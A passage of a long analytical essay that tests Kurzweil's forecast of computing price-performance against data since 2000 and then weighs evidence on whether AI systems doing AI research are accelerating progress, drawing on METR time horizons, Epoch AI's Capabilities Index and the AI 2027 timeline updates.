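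Tuomi had not claimed that. He wrote that technology had undoubtedly advanced rapidly, but objected that it had not done so at a regular rate. Muehlhauser and Rieber noted that the two men meant different things by "exponential".

Tuomi used "exponential" strictly, to mean growth at a constant rate. Kurzweil did not believe growth was exponential in that sense either, because the growth rate of his curve kept rising. Irregular doubling times therefore refuted the popular 18-month rule but not the claim that growth was speeding up. To test that claim, Tuomi would have needed data from before 1971 and a comparison between accelerating curves and curves with a break in the growth rate.

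Kurzweil's comparison of two machines doesn't settle the question either. If the older one cost $3 million and he bought the newer one in 2003, speed per dollar rose six-million-fold in 36 years, before adjusting for inflation. That is an average doubling time of about 19 months, but curves with different shapes can give the same average. Kurzweil's smooth formula and Nordhaus's spline, which has a slow decade and a jump in 1985, both give a gain of about 35 million times over the same 36 years.

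## Computing prices since 2000 compared with the forecast

Kurzweil fitted his formula to twentieth-century machines, so later prices are an independent test of it. The formula's doubling time falls from 14 months in 2000 to less than 11 months in 2026. Actual doubling times for ordinary processors grew much longer, and even for AI chips the doubling time has recently been about 20 months.

### Ordinary processors up to 2022

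In *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, Coyle and Hampton (2023) extended Nordhaus's approach to 2022. They chained processors' scores on three versions of the SPEC benchmark and matched each processor with its inflation-adjusted price. Like Nordhaus, they fitted a spline, and they let its slope change in 2005 and 2015.

| Period | Yearly fall in cost, base-10 logarithm | Yearly gain in computing per dollar | Doubling time | Doubling time in Kurzweil's formula |
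|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2005 | 0.195 | 1.57 times | 1.5 years | 14 months |
| 2005–2015 | 0.090 | 1.23 times | 3.4 years | 13 months |
| 2015–2022 | 0.014 | 1.03 times | 21 years | 12 months |

The paper's table is easy to misread because it multiplies base-10 logarithms by 100 and labels them as percentages. Its first figure, 19.5, means that costs fell by 36 percent a year and halved every year and a half, not that they fell by 19.5 percent a year and halved every 3.2 years. In the natural logarithms that Nordhaus uses, the three rates are 45, 21 and 3 percent a year.

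Over the 22 years, processor performance per dollar rose about 90-fold, whereas Kurzweil's formula gives a two-million-fold increase.

The doubling time of 21 years is the least reliable figure in the table. It comes from an average of four tests, which differ in two ways. Some use whole numbers (integers) and others use floating-point numbers, the computer's version of scientific notation. Some time a single task, while others count how many tasks a machine completes in a given time. These are the doubling times for each test:

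| Test | 2000–2005 | 2005–2015 | 2015–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integer, many tasks | 1.2 years | 2.8 years | 5.9 years |
| Floating-point, many tasks | 1.2 years | 2.9 years | 7.2 years |
| Integer, single task | 2.7 years | 4.8 years | 12.5 years |
| Floating-point, single task | 1.9 years | 3.6 years | none (cost rose 15% a year) |

Without the last row, the average doubling time for 2015–2022 would be about eight years. Coyle and Hampton suggest that demand from AI and other heavy users may have raised the price of machines with good floating-point performance, and that chip shortages during the pandemic added to the increase. But the slowdown began before the pandemic and appears in every row.

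The sample has other weaknesses. SPEC scores come mainly from expensive servers, and many of the prices come from online shops. Processor prices can also move differently from the prices of whole computers, which Nordhaus used. These weaknesses are unlikely to account for the difference between a doubling time of one year and one of six years.

The date of the slowdown is less clear. Coyle and Hampton's abstract dates it to the mid-2010s "but not earlier", yet in their results the average rate fell by more than half after 2005. Performance on the many-task tests kept improving at its old pace until about 2015, but performance per dollar did not. They also chose the two break years in advance, so the spline can't show exactly when growth slowed.

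AI Impacts had already reported signs of a slowdown in 2015. Computing power per dollar had grown about tenfold every four years for a quarter of a century, but over the latest six to eight years the pace was closer to tenfold every 10 to 16 years. That lengthens the doubling time from 14 months to between three and five years. The slower estimate comes partly from prices for 2011–2017, a period in which AI Impacts found no further slowing. Muehlhauser and Rieber's series still showed tenfold growth every four years between 2000 and 2014, although it too dropped off sharply at the end.

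### The end of Dennard scaling

Until about 2004, chipmakers could double the number of transistors on a chip without increasing its power consumption. This relationship is called Dennard scaling, after the IBM engineer Robert Dennard. It follows from a formula for the power that a transistor uses when it switches:

power ∝ C·V²·f

C is the capacitance, which determines how much charge each switch moves, V is the voltage and f is the clock speed. If engineers shrink every length to 71 percent, twice as many transistors fit in the same area. Capacitance and voltage both fall to 71 percent, and the clock can run 1.41 times as fast. Each transistor then uses 0.71 × 0.5 × 1.41, or half, as much power as before, so the chip as a whole uses the same amount. With twice the transistors and a faster clock, it can do 2.8 times as much work.

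The scaling ended because lowering the voltage further would have increased current leakage. At a fixed voltage, doubling the number of transistors raises the chip's power consumption by 41 percent, or doubles it if the clock also speeds up as before. Chipmakers had no good way to remove that much heat, so they stopped raising clock speeds.

If a new generation of chips arrives every two years and clock speeds stop rising, the performance gain per generation falls from 2.8 times to 2 times, and the doubling time lengthens from 16 months to 24. Processor improvement slowed by more than that. The several processors on each newer chip often cannot share a single task, which is probably why processors improved less on the single-task tests between 2005 and 2015. Moore's law also showed signs of slowing.

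Graphics processors (GPUs) could put extra transistors to use without a faster clock, because they were built to apply the same calculation to many pixels at once. The same design suits neural networks, and from around 2010 AI researchers increasingly ran them on GPUs. Google and others later designed chips specifically for AI.

### Graphics processors and AI chips

Computing per dollar grew faster on GPUs than on ordinary processors, but its growth also slowed. Coyle and Hampton used data on 470 GPUs collected by Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI. Between 2006 and 2015, the cost of computing on these GPUs fell by 0.142 a year in base-10 logarithms, so computing per dollar grew 39% a year and doubled every 2.1 years. From then until 2022, the cost fell by 0.081 a year on the same scale, so computing per dollar grew 21% a year and doubled every 3.7 years.

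How much this helped computer users depends on how much of their work ran on GPUs, which nobody has measured. Coyle and Hampton assumed the share was 1 percent in 2006 and tried two growth rates. The combined doubling time for 2015–2022 is 16 years if the share grew by 10 percent a year, and 3.6 years if it grew by 30 percent a year and reached half of all computing.

These figures are for 32-bit arithmetic, which stores each number in 32 binary digits. Shorter numbers are less precise but need less memory and smaller circuits, and neural networks tolerate the loss of precision well. Epoch AI notes that AI developers have been moving to shorter formats as chipmakers build hardware for them. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) finds that AI chips on average run about 8 times as fast with 16-bit numbers as with 32-bit ones, 13 times as fast with 8-bit numbers and 18 times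 as fast with 4-bit numbers. Part of this gain comes from tensor cores, circuits that only multiply grids of numbers.

The pace of improvement therefore depends on the number format:

| Measure | Data from | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit speed per dollar, all kinds of GPU | 2006–2021 | 2.5 years |
| 32-bit speed per dollar, chips used for AI | 2010–2023 | 2.1 years |
| 16-bit speed per AI chip, regardless of price | 2016–2025 | 2.3 years |
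| Bit-operations per dollar, AI chips sold | 2023–2025 | 1.7 years |

The last row is the most recent and the most useful for price-performance. Epoch AI multiplies the number of operations per second by the number of bits in each, so an 8-bit operation counts half as much as a 16-bit one, and using shorter numbers does not by itself raise a chip's measured performance. It also weights each chip by how much buyers spent on it. On this measure, performance per dollar grew by about 49 percent a year between the start of 2023 and the end of 2025, with an uncertainty range of 36 to 66 percent.

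Within those three years, growth was only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then jumped to roughly a doubling per year as buyers switched to Blackwell, Nvidia's new generation of chips. A longer comparison suggests that the jump was an ordinary change of generation rather than an acceleration. Per dollar, Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 is about 37 times as powerful as its P100 of 2016. This is 5.2 doublings in about nine years, or one every 1.7 years, the same pace as since 2023.

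All these figures use the peak speeds in manufacturers' specifications. AI training typically achieves 20 to 70 percent of the peak, partly because chips have to wait for data. The speed at which AI chips read and write memory has doubled only about every four years, so real performance may have improved less than the table suggests.

### The forecast for 2026

For the start of 2026, the formula in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* gives 1.1 × 10¹⁷ calculations per second for $1,000. The formula was still accurate in 2010, at least for graphics cards. The GeForce GTX 580 went on sale in November 2010 for $499, or about $735 in 2025 dollars, and could do 1.58 trillion 32-bit operations per second, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia GeForce GTX 580*. That is 2.1 × 10¹² operations per second for $1,000, close to the formula's 2.0 × 10¹² for that month.

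The GB300 suits the other end of the comparison because buyers spent more on it than on any other AI chip in the last quarter of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it delivers 2.33 times as many bit-operations per dollar as Nvidia's older H100, priced at $26,000, and about 200 times the total performance of the P100. Together these figures imply a price of around $43,000 for the GB300. Epoch AI lists the chip's speed as 80 trillion operations per second with 32-bit numbers and 2,500 trillion with 16-bit numbers.

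The table also includes a 2022 gaming card, the AMD Radeon RX 7900 XTX, which had the best 32-bit price-performance in Epoch AI's 2023 data.

| Chip and number format | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Gain since the GTX 580 | Kurzweil's formula | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTX 580 (2010), 32-bit | 2.1 × 10¹² | | 2.0 × 10¹² | none |
| RX 7900 XTX (2022), 32-bit | about 6 × 10¹³ | almost 30 times | 9.5 × 10¹⁵ | 160 times |
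| GB300 (2025), 32-bit | 1.9 × 10¹² | none | 1.1 × 10¹⁷ | 60,000 times |
| GB300 (2025), 16-bit | 5.8 × 10¹³ | 27 times | 1.1 × 10¹⁷ | 1,900 times |
| GB300 (2025), 4-bit | 3.5 × 10¹⁴ | 165 times | 1.1 × 10¹⁷ | 310 times |

The 32-bit figure for the GB300 understates the technology's progress. Nvidia designed the chip for shorter numbers and sells it to data centres at a high margin, whereas the GTX 580 was a consumer product. The 2022 gaming card is a better guide to progress in 32-bit arithmetic, and its improvement over the GTX 580 amounts to a doubling every two and a half years. The 4-bit row is the most favourable count because it treats all of the GB300's bit-operations as 4-bit calculations.

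Using prices for chips alone also makes the record look slightly better than it is, because $1,000 has to buy a working computer. Using 2005 dollars instead of 2025 dollars would matter less, changing the results by less than a factor of two.

In 2025, the GB300's performance per dollar in 16-bit arithmetic reached the level that the formula gives for late 2015, about ten years behind the forecast. The gap is growing because the forecast performance doubles almost twice as fast as that of actual chips. If performance per dollar continues to grow by 49 percent a year, $1,000 will buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second, Kurzweil's estimate for one human brain, in about 2039 instead of 2023. Given the margin of error in the growth rate, the date could be anywhere from 2036 to 2043. Kurzweil also forecast that the same computing power would cost one cent by around 2037. At the current pace, that would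 happen in the late 2060s.

### Shorter numbers, cheaper clouds and better algorithms

One can reasonably argue that calculations on short numbers should count in full. Kurzweil was interested in the computing power needed to imitate a brain, and if 4-bit arithmetic is enough for a neural network, extra digits waste money. Counting these calculations in full reduces the shortfall from a factor of 1,900 to a factor of 310. But shortening numbers is a limited source of growth, because chipmakers have already gone from 32 bits to 4 and can halve the length only twice more before they reach a single bit.

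Shorter numbers also help explain why Kurzweil's recent figures show so much faster growth than those for ordinary processors. His 2024 book reports an 11,200-fold gain in computing per dollar between 2005 and 2023, in a series that ends with a Google AI chip. The processors in Coyle and Hampton's sample gained only about tenfold between 2005 and 2022. A buyer who switched from processors to AI chips got much more computing, but only for work that suits those chips, and the gain from switching happens only once.

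Profit margins seem to explain only a small part of the shortfall. Nvidia charges far more for its chips than they cost to make, and a measure of technology arguably should not include that markup. Google's TPU v6e gives a rough idea of the markup's effect, because Epoch AI values it at what Google pays its manufacturing partners. It delivers about two and a half times as many bit-operations per dollar as the GB300. In 16-bit arithmetic, it performs 2.2 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second for $1,000, which is still only about 1/500 of what the formula predicts.

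Cloud computing lets people rent a machine by the hour instead of buying one that stands idle for most of the week. Nordhaus assumed that owners use a computer for 2,000 hours a year. A cloud company that kept the same machine busy all year would spread its price over 4.4 times as many hours, but this too is a one-time gain. Coyle and Hampton tracked the performance-adjusted price of renting two popular types of Amazon server in the UK. The price fell fastest around late 2013, as new competitors entered the market, and more slowly after the mid-2010s.

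Better algorithms are the strongest argument for the forecast. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) cautions that software often brings large speed-ups on top of those from hardware. *The Price of Progress* (2025), which measures the combined effect for AI, finds that the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering has fallen by a factor of five to ten each year. At that rate, the price halves about every four to five months, much faster than the formula predicts.

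Kurzweil counted faster algorithms among the innovations that multiply computing power. But his formula predicts calculations per second, whereas a better algorithm reduces the number of calculations a program needs. To include algorithms fairly, he would also have had to count their improvement in earlier decades. The fall in AI prices also partly reflects competition between suppliers. The price data cover only a few years, so they can't show whether prices are falling faster than in the past.

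### More computing because of more spending

The total computing available for AI has grown much faster than price-performance because companies have bought far more chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers about 500 large AI systems that began operating between 2019 and early 2025. The 16-bit performance of the leading systems grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, doubling every nine months. The number of chips per system and the performance per chip each grew by a factor of about 1.6 a year.

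The cost of the hardware, adjusted for inflation, grew by a factor of 1.9 a year. Dividing the 2.5-fold annual growth in performance by 1.9 shows that performance per dollar grew by a factor of only about 1.3 a year, doubling every two and a half years. In logarithmic terms, about 70 percent of the growth in performance came from higher spending and 30 percent from cheaper computing. The estimate is rough because the data cover only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, and Pilz and colleagues had to estimate many of the costs. The data also largely predate the Blackwell chips.

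Kurzweil's formula forecasts price-performance, the computing speed that $1,000 buys, rather than the total speed of the largest systems. In March 2025 the largest known system was Colossus, which xAI built with 200,000 Nvidia chips. Its peak speed of 2 × 10²⁰ operations per second is 20,000 times Kurzweil's estimate for a human brain. But the hardware cost about $7 billion, so $1,000 bought only 2.9 × 10¹³ operations per second. If the trends continue, the leading system in 2030 will cost $200 billion and reach 2 × 10²² operations per second. That is 10¹⁴ operations per second for $1,000, compared with the 2.8 × 10¹⁸ that Kurzweil's formula gives for that year.

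The computing used to train a single AI model has grown even faster. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the growth for leading language models at 5 times a year since 2020, which means a doubling every 5.2 months and a total gain of about 10,000 times. Training costs have risen 3.5 times a year, so higher spending accounts for roughly four-fifths of this growth in logarithmic terms. Developers have used more chips at once and run them for longer.

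Even these totals have not clearly accelerated. Pilz and colleagues cite earlier estimates that training computing has grown 4 to 5 times a year since 2010, so the current rate is at most slightly higher. The total power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, in the rush that followed ChatGPT, but Epoch AI finds that it has since grown only about 2.5 times a year. Electricity supply may slow growth further. The leading system of 2030 would need 9 gigawatts, the output of nine nuclear reactors, compared with 300 megawatts for Colossus.

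The spending boom also tests Kurzweil's equations, in which the growth rate of price-performance rises in proportion to the resources devoted to computing. Spending on the largest AI systems rose almost fiftyfold between 2019 and 2025, yet AI chips improved at about the same pace after 2023 as they had on average since 2016. Most of the money bought existing chips instead of paying for research, and research takes years to reach the market, so some of the effect may come later. But if the growth rate were proportional to spending, the increase would be obvious by now.

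## AI systems that do AI research, and whether progress has accelerated

Better algorithms let developers train a better model on the same chips. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues report that algorithmic progress between 2019 and 2026 cut the computing needed to match GPT-2, an early language model, by a factor of 700. That is equivalent to halving it about every nine months. AI systems now do part of the research that produces these gains, so software has its own feedback loop.

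### The software loop

AI systems write code and run experiments, and researchers use the results to improve the algorithms that train the next models. Those models are more capable even if the hardware stays the same, so they can do more of the research.

Unlike a new chip, a better training method needs no new factory, and developers can use it in their next training run. Forethought therefore argues that a runaway loop is possible even if chipmaking is slow, because AI systems could become far more capable through software alone, on chips that companies already own.

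Experiments are harder to speed up. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90 percent of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and 10 percent for final training runs. If AI systems produced twice as many ideas but the number of chips stayed the same, many couldn't be tested right away. Forethought replies that better algorithms also reduce the computing each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them.

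That reply holds only to the extent that small experiments show what will work in large models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that training algorithms improve by a factor of 2.5 a year for the largest models but only 1.5 for small ones. Some of the progress therefore seems to depend on a growing supply of computing, and might slow if that supply stopped growing.

Software gains may also come in spurts. AI helps most where a computer can check the result automatically, such as in making a program run faster. But a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. Similarly, if training needs two processes that cost the same, making one ten times cheaper cuts the total cost by 45 percent, and making it free cuts the total by only half.

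### How strong the loop has to be

Cunningham and colleagues rewrite the condition for a feedback exponent above 1 as a product of three factors that researchers can measure separately:

(g_A / g_R) × (effect of capability on research input) × (effect of efficiency on capability) > 1

g_A is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, and g_R is the growth rate of research input. Each effect is the percentage change that results from a 1 percent change. If the product exceeds 1, efficiency grows faster and faster even with a fixed number of people and chips, which Cunningham and colleagues call self-sustaining acceleration.

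If AI systems did all the research, and research input rose in proportion to efficiency, only g_A/g_R would matter. Forethought found that this ratio was probably above 1, but the result depends on how fast algorithms improve. Cunningham and colleagues collected estimates that staff at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year and the supply of AI chips grew 3.3-fold. The table assumes that research input triples each year.

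| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | g_A / g_R |
|---|---|---|
| Initial training, largest models | 2.5 times | 0.83 |
| Initial training, earlier estimate | 3 times | 1.0 |
| All stages of training | 3.5 times | 1.14 |
| All stages of training, highest estimate | 10 times | 2.1 |

The estimates fall on both sides of the threshold. Even a ratio above 1 would not determine how far the acceleration could go. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, also model the initial speed-up from full automation, the diminishing returns to more researchers working in parallel, and how far software is from its limits.

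Cunningham and colleagues measure AI capability in points on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. They calculate that, with research partly automated as it is today, each extra point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent for acceleration to sustain itself. Engineers' own reports suggest a gain of about 9 percent per point since the launch of coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs by themselves. Over ten points, productivity would grow by a factor of 2.4 at 9 percent per point, compared with a factor of four at 15 percent. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that feedback loops are "not currently strong enough to generate a self-sustaining acceleration", but add that the gain per point has been rising.

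As with chips, a loop below the threshold can still speed up progress. Nine percent is about 0.6 of the threshold. If people and chips keep increasing at a steady rate, a loop of that strength eventually makes progress 1/(1 − 0.6), or 2.5, times as fast as it would be without one. At 0.8 of the threshold, progress becomes five times as fast. A doubling in the pace of AI research would therefore not show that the loop had passed the threshold.

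*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also finds that rapid progress is possible without self-amplification. In its model, the feedback loop can also pass the threshold for self-amplification before anyone can see an acceleration. If companies learn from each other, the whole field can pass that threshold even when no single company does.

### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of AI progress over several years comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50 percent time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50 percent success rate. A model with a one-hour horizon may finish such tasks in much less than an hour. The tasks are mostly in programming and research. The horizon had been doubling about every seven months since 2019, and possibly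 faster from 2024.

METR (2026) re-estimated the trend in January 2026 with more tasks:

| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (with old estimates for models before 2023) |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The doubling time gets shorter down each column, but either a hyperbola or a single break in the trend would produce that pattern. The three periods overlap and end at the same date, so a later starting date leaves more of the slow years out of the average.

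Individual models give a better test of whether progress has accelerated. On the new tasks, GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes in March 2023 and GPT-4o about five minutes in May 2024, only half a doubling in 14 months. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an hour in February 2025, a doubling every 80 days. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes that November, a doubling every 113 days. So growth was much faster after mid-2024, but it did not keep getting faster. The evidence is weak, because the margin of error for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes. At the upper end, the last doubling time would be 76 days instead of 113.

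The trend also depends on the choice of tasks. With the new set, METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent. Lowering the early values and raising the late ones made the trend steeper, although the models had not changed. METR increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest.

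In March 2026, METR corrected its statistical model in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent, or a third of a doubling. This was too little to change the trend much. The shortage of long tasks is a more serious problem, because METR regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks, and the leading horizon reached roughly 17 hours in April 2026, according to the website Globaia. Using data up to that month, Poleg puts METR's doubling time at about 188 days for the whole period and 129 days since 2023, close to the January figures. The series cannot show whether growth has sped up since then.

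### Epoch's Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index avoids this ceiling by combining more than fifty benchmarks, so that harder tests can take over when the best models solve nearly all of the easier ones. Its statistical model estimates how capable each AI model is and how difficult each benchmark is at the same time, using models that took several of the same tests. For a related index of mathematics tests, Epoch AI uses the formula

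P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

P is the probability of a correct answer, θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. P depends on θ and b only through the gap between them, so the scale has no natural zero or unit. For the Capabilities Index, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* finds that the best score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and about 15 points a year after that. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts this acceleration at 90 percent and also finds a 40 percent acceleration in METR's time horizon, dated to October 2024. Both dates are close to the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. In a later analysis, Epoch AI finds that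 the best score has risen linearly since September 2024, at 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without this training.

Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* looks for a single breakpoint, a method that will not reveal gradual acceleration, and it acknowledges that real accelerations might be more continuous. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) therefore compared eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola, on four measures of progress. It fitted each curve to the early data and checked how well it predicted the next six months. Nagy and colleagues had not applied this forecasting test to their long series.

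On three of the measures, including the Capabilities Index and METR's horizon, two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best predictions. The line for reasoning models starts higher and rises two to three times as fast. But several accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so Epoch AI could not determine the exact form of the acceleration. The century of hardware data also gives stronger evidence of acceleration than of its exact form.

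The fourth measure, based on a set of unusual machine-learning problems, showed no acceleration. Models had only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, and the measure included only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The three measures that showed acceleration mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and developers can train models on the results. Progress on other tasks may not have sped up as much.

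The newest scores could be the start of another change in slope. Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025, and Globaia puts the record at 174 a year later, held by Claude Fable 5.2. That 20-point gain is well above the earlier 14 points a year, but much of it came in a jump that November. One model is not enough to show that the slope has changed, and Epoch AI regularly refits the index, which can move scores by a few points.

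### Why the answer depends on the scale

The statistical model behind the Capabilities Index determines how far apart the scores are, so a straight line in the index does not show that AI ability is growing linearly in any wider sense. The essay *General capability* compares the index to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 is not really the same increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100.

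One series in this section rises 14 points a year and the other, the time horizon, doubles every 129 days, so each doubling corresponds to about 5 points. The same progress is therefore a straight line in points and an exponential in minutes. A new index defined as 2^(points/5) would rank the models in the same order but grow exponentially, and raising 2 to the power of that index would make the growth double exponential.

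The time horizon is measured in minutes, which are a natural unit, so it makes sense to ask whether it grows exponentially. But doubling the horizon from one hour to two may take a larger or smaller gain in ability than doubling it from one minute to two. If long tasks are mostly short tasks joined together, a small improvement in reliability could produce a large rise in the horizon.

Some comparisons do not depend on the scale. If two groups of models cover the same range of scores and one takes half as long, that group improved faster however the index is rescaled. The comparison with the threshold that Cunningham and colleagues calculated also holds if the units change. If each index point were half as large, the required gain per point would fall from 15 percent to about 7 percent and the estimated gain from 9 percent to about 4 percent, so the loop would fall short of the threshold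 by the same proportion.

### Shrinking doubling times in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo. Its accompanying timelines model gave considerable weight to a version of METR's trend in which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last.

If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, all the doublings together take 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40 months. The time horizon therefore becomes infinite after 40 months, as in hyperbolic growth with a feedback exponent of about 1.15.

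The blogger titotal criticised this assumption in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). One objection was that the starting horizon hardly affects the forecast. In the example above, a horizon that starts at one hour reaches a working month of 167 hours after 22 months. One that starts at one minute takes 30 months, only eight months longer. With a constant doubling time of four months, the delay would be almost two years, so the forecast depends more on the assumed shape of the curve than on the measured ability of the models.

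The best argument for the assumption is that an AI able to do anything a person can do would have no limit on the length of the tasks it could complete. Its horizon would be infinite at a finite level of ability, so at some point the horizon must grow faster than ability does. The argument is sound, but it doesn't show when this faster growth starts or how sharp the change is. It also covers only how the horizon relates to ability, so it isn't evidence that AI research is speeding up.

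In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) revised both the method and the dates of the earlier forecasts. It shortened the estimated current doubling time from five and a half months to between four and four and a half, partly because METR's new set of tasks had steepened the trend. Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

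In their August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged that people strongly disagree about how superexponential the trend should be, which can lead to "vastly different predictions". They also doubted whether any finite horizon would correspond to a fully automated programmer. They therefore added two other methods, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and one on AI companies' revenue.

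Revenue has a natural unit, but its growth can also mislead. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total rises, the total grows faster even if each company's growth rate stays the same.

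### Evidence from inside the companies

Anthropic has published a monthly index of how much of its research its Claude models do. It divides the work into 378 kinds of task and rates each from 0, for no AI, to 5, for full automation. Claude "leads" a task when it does most of it from a general request and a person approves the result. According to Globaia's summary, the share of work at that level rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. No part of the work was fully automated.

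Anthropic uses Claude to rate the tasks. Claude's ratings matched staff ratings exactly 59 percent of the time, while two staff members rating the same task matched each other 35 percent of the time. But the share of tasks that AI leads does not measure how much faster the work gets done. If the remaining tasks are the slowest ones, AI could lead a quarter of the work and save much less than a quarter of the time.

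METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tried to measure the speed of progress directly. From August to October, METR's researchers examined Anthropic's internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and interviewed staff. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true factor was 1.3 or 3, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

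The main evidence is Anthropic's version of the Capabilities Index. Scores rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards, a 1.9-fold increase in the rate (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give factors from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the factor to 1.4. That figure may be more accurate if Anthropic was behind its rivals in 2025 and then caught up, but it may be too low if the rivals' earlier models were better tuned to the benchmarks.

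METR ruled out faster growth in training computing as the cause and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration in October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports two further cautions from METR: the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If it was, a return to the normal pace would look like acceleration.

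Anthropic's employees gave a much higher figure in informal polls, where users of its best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence. Even if they are right, the company as a whole does not speed up by the same factor. If AI does 45 percent of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the other 55 percent unchanged, total progress is only 1.7 times as fast.

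Outsiders cannot check most of METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that the details could help others go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up research but said it was hard to know by how much. A sceptic quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) objected that the report "is missing too much".

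The missing data matter for distinguishing a single jump from a steeper trend. Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone are compatible with a single jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. The evidence for a steeper trend depends on the scores of internal models. METR's assessment is not fully independent of the earlier paper on feedback loops, because Cunningham and his colleague Parker Whitfill worked on both.

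Data from other companies are less dramatic. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares forecasts with figures that OpenAI and Google have released on their own use of AI. He finds that the models manage much shorter tasks in real research than METR's trend suggests. The length of task they could handle at OpenAI with an 80 percent success rate also grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend or *AI 2027* predicted.

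Naam attributes the gap to benchmarks that favour clear-cut tasks over messy real work. His finding is strong evidence against reading METR's horizons as the length of job a company can hand over to AI. It is weaker evidence about Anthropic, which has not released comparable data, and a few months are too short to establish a growth rate. According to Zvi's *AI #196*, OpenAI has also published how its initial training has improved over time, measured by how well models predict text, and has proposed using that measure to track the pace of progress.

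### A jump or a loop

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised the *AI 2027* forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, within days of METR's report. They calculate that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast, a speed-up that came about five months earlier than in their original scenario. Three months before the update, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4 percent even in their most aggressive model. They now think an AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

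This forecast depends less on shrinking doubling times than their 2025 model did. One simple method extends the recent pace without further acceleration and still gives July or September 2027. Another extends employees' reported productivity gains exponentially and gives mid-2028. Their full model, in which automation keeps raising the pace, gives February 2027 when they keep only the runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up. The main change is therefore a higher estimate of the current pace, which they take from METR's judgement of one company.

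METR's data fit both a one-time jump and a loop in which each gain speeds up the next. According to Globaia's account of the forecasters' model, a jump would produce about two years of progress in 2027, measured at the pace of 2024 to mid-2025, while a loop would produce four to five. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but said it was not confident and had changed its view several times during the assessment. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Zvi agrees with the direction of the revised forecasts but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent.
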